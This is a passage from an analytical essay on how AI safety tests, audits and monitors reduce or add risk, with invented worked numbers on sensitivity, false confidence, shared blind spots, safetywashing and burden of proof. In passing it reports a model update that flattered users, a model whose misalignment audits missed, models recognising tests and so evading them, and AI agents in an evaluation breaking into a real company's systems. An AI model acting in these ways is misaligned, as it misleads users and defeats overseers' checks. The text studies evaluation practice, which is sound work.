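In symbols, let s be the test's sensitivity, a the share of findings the developer acts on, k the share of harm that the other safeguards stop, and q the share of clean results after which the developer drops them. The test lowers the risk if

s × a × (1 − k) > (1 − s) × q × k

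The left side is the harm the test prevents, and the right side is the harm false confidence allows. The table varies the sensitivity while holding the developer's response to findings at 60% and the other safeguards at 40%.

| Test's sensitivity | Risk if safeguards stay | Risk if every clean result ends them | Share of clean results that can end them before testing does net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
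| 20% | 5.3% | 8.5% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 6.2% | 90% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 3.2% | Any share |

False confidence is a serious objection to insensitive tests but a minor one to sensitive tests. It also matters more when the other safeguards are good. If those safeguards stop 80% of the harm, the risk without testing is only 2%. Adding the test with 50% sensitivity lowers the risk to 1.4% if the developer keeps the safeguards, but raises it to 5.4% if the developer drops them after every clean result. The test does net harm if the developer drops them after more than 15% of clean results.

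If the developer never acts on a test's findings, the left side of the inequality is zero. Such a test is "security theater". It can't reduce the risk, however sensitive it is, and it does harm if anyone becomes less careful because of it.

The example uses invented numbers and leaves out the resources spent on testing and false alarms. Testing can also cause harm directly. In July 2026, AI agents in a security evaluation broke into a real company's systems.

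### What developers have done with results

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the clearest recent case of a finding that changed a decision. The alignment tests behind that decision exposed the model's faults to people who could stop the release, and that was enough, even though none of the tests could have proved the model safe.

This counters the suspicion that companies will never let test results stop a release. It does not show how often they act on what they find, because outsiders rarely hear about findings that a company ignored. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, no finding led to a decision against release. Some developers changed their models in response to the findings, but the share of effective responses is unknown.

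Inconclusive results can also change decisions, by making companies more cautious rather than falsely confident. In 2025, some companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons.

An update to GPT-4o shows how good test results can create false confidence. OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its scored tests and trials with users looked good. The tests had not measured how much the model flattered users, and OpenAI had to withdraw the update because of this flattery.

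In other cases, people read too much into clean results, but the cases don't show that anyone dropped a safeguard. They include the underpowered evaluations that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi identified and the audits that missed the severity of Mythos 5's misalignment. Nobody knows how often such mistakes lead a developer to weaken its protections, so nobody can estimate q reliably. A developer can keep q low by deciding before a test which safeguards will stay in place if the test finds nothing.

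### Blind spots that checks share

The example assumed that the other safeguards stop 40% of the harm whether or not the test can find the fault. But they might be good at stopping the same faults the test finds. The table compares three possibilities. In each, the safeguards stop 40% of the harm overall, so the risk without a test is 6%.

| | Harm stopped, if the test can find the fault | Harm stopped, if it cannot | Risk with the test |
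|---|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spots | 70% | 10% | 5.1% |
| Independent | 40% | 40% | 4.2% |
| Complementary | 10% | 70% | 3.3% |

The same test reduces the risk three times as much when the other safeguards complement it as when they share its blind spots. This supports Nanda's preference for checks that fail in different ways. It also makes the number of checks an unreliable measure of safety, since ten tests that a model can recognise as tests may all miss the same hidden fault.

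The evidence on whether AI safeguards share blind spots is mixed. Anthropic's monitoring and its screening of training data both caught the planted fault that its audit had missed, so they did not share the audit's blind spot in that case. But evaluation awareness can weaken benchmarks, red teaming and automated audits together, because the model may recognize any of them as a test. An AI investigator and an AI judge built on the same model may also overlook the same things.

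Developers can measure how much their checks overlap by planting faults in an AI system and recording which checks catch each one. A new tool adds little if it finds only faults that cheaper checks already find. A less sensitive tool may be worth more if it finds faults that those checks miss.

### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

A test can also be accurate but a poor measure of safety. "Safetywashing" means presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety. Richard Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with models' general capability. A more knowledgeable model would choose more of the right answers on a multiple-choice quiz about safe doses, even if it were just as likely to help a user poison someone.

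Some of that improvement is real, because an assistant with more knowledge of medicines probably makes fewer unintentional mistakes about doses, which makes its users safer. But the developer would have improved its knowledge anyway, so the higher score is not evidence that any safety research worked. Kaur's finding that several existing test sets are large enough to detect a 1% failure rate helps only if failures on those tests reflect the fault in question rather than a lack of knowledge.

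Researchers can check a benchmark by comparing models of similar ability, or by planting a fault in one copy of a model and seeing whether its score changes. If the faulty copy scores as well as the original, the benchmark cannot detect that fault, even if scores have risen from one generation of models to the next.

### Who has to show what

Rules for using these tools must also settle what happens when a test finds nothing. Akash (2023), in *Reframing the burden of proof*, argued that developers should have to show that their models are safe, rather than being allowed to release them unless somebody shows that they are dangerous. Akash's reasons were that the possible harm is far greater than the harm from a delay, that tests may miss many kinds of danger, and that outside auditors have less money, expertise and access than the companies they check. Akash compared this to medicines, where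 American regulators expect the manufacturer to supply the evidence before a drug goes on sale. *Affirmative safety* (2024) makes the same point about high-risk industries in general.

Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. An assistant that fails on one in 1,000 questions has a 59% chance of passing a 520-question test without a failure. If the burden is on the auditor, the developer may release the assistant after it passes. If the developer must show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 answers without a failure.

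But moving the burden of proof does not improve the tools. One participant in the *Reframing the burden of proof* discussion preferred the term "burden of evidence", because in practice a developer will say that it put a certain amount of effort into red teaming and found no problems. A developer could satisfy a badly written rule by running an insensitive test many times, so the rule must require evidence that the test would have found a fault if there were one.

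*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that nobody can ensure that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. Developers could comply with a law requiring this of AI models only by keeping the models from the public, which would give the few companies with full access a great deal of power. This is a strong objection to requiring a guarantee, but a much weaker one to requiring evidence that the rate of harm is tolerable for a stated use.

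Someone must then decide what is tolerable. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* calls verification meaningless without a safety standard for the application. That is true for clean results, which cannot show that a system is safe enough until someone has defined "safe enough". But it overstates the case for bad results, because a transcript of a lethal dose shows a problem under any reasonable standard.

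Copying another industry's regulation does not resolve the question. Another participant in the *Reframing the burden of proof* discussion agreed that the burden belongs on companies, but thought that America's drug regulator had kept some safe and effective medicines from patients, and would rather copy aviation. But aviation regulators require failure rates that no amount of testing can demonstrate, and they rely on a kind of design knowledge that nobody has for neural networks.

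The timing of tests also matters. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that staff may misuse a model inside the company, that the model may be misaligned, and that thieves may steal its weights. A test just before public release comes too late to prevent any of these. METR therefore wants earlier evaluations, and better forecasts of a model's abilities before it is trained. Whoever bears the burden of proof should have to meet it while the developer can still change its plans.

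### Criteria for a useful tool

The worked example gives four criteria for judging a particular tool, but it can't show whether interpretability or red teaming as a whole is worthwhile.

Researchers need to measure the tool's sensitivity to the kind of fault in question and its false-positive rate. False confidence is a much more serious danger if the sensitivity is 20% than if it is 90%. Researchers can't determine sensitivity from a clean result alone, so they have to test the tool on models known to have the fault.

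A diagnostic tool should also catch faults that other checks miss. A developer can establish this only by testing the tool and the other checks on the same faults, so separate success rates are not enough.

A diagnostic tool's results must be able to change a decision. Before the test, the developer should say which findings would delay or stop the release and who has the authority to do so. Outside testers with little access to the model may be limited in what they can find, but their findings can still matter if the developer has committed to a response.

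Finally, testers who report a clean result should state what they looked for, how rare a fault they could have missed, and which safeguards the result does not justify removing. For 520 clean answers from the medicines assistant, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.6%, provided that the questions resembled real use and the judge recognised every dangerous answer.

Early research will rarely meet all four criteria. The first experiments on a new way of reading activations cannot include a detection rate for faults in a product. Funding such work as a long-term investment, as Potts recommends, is reasonable provided that nobody uses the method to support a release before someone has measured what it can detect.
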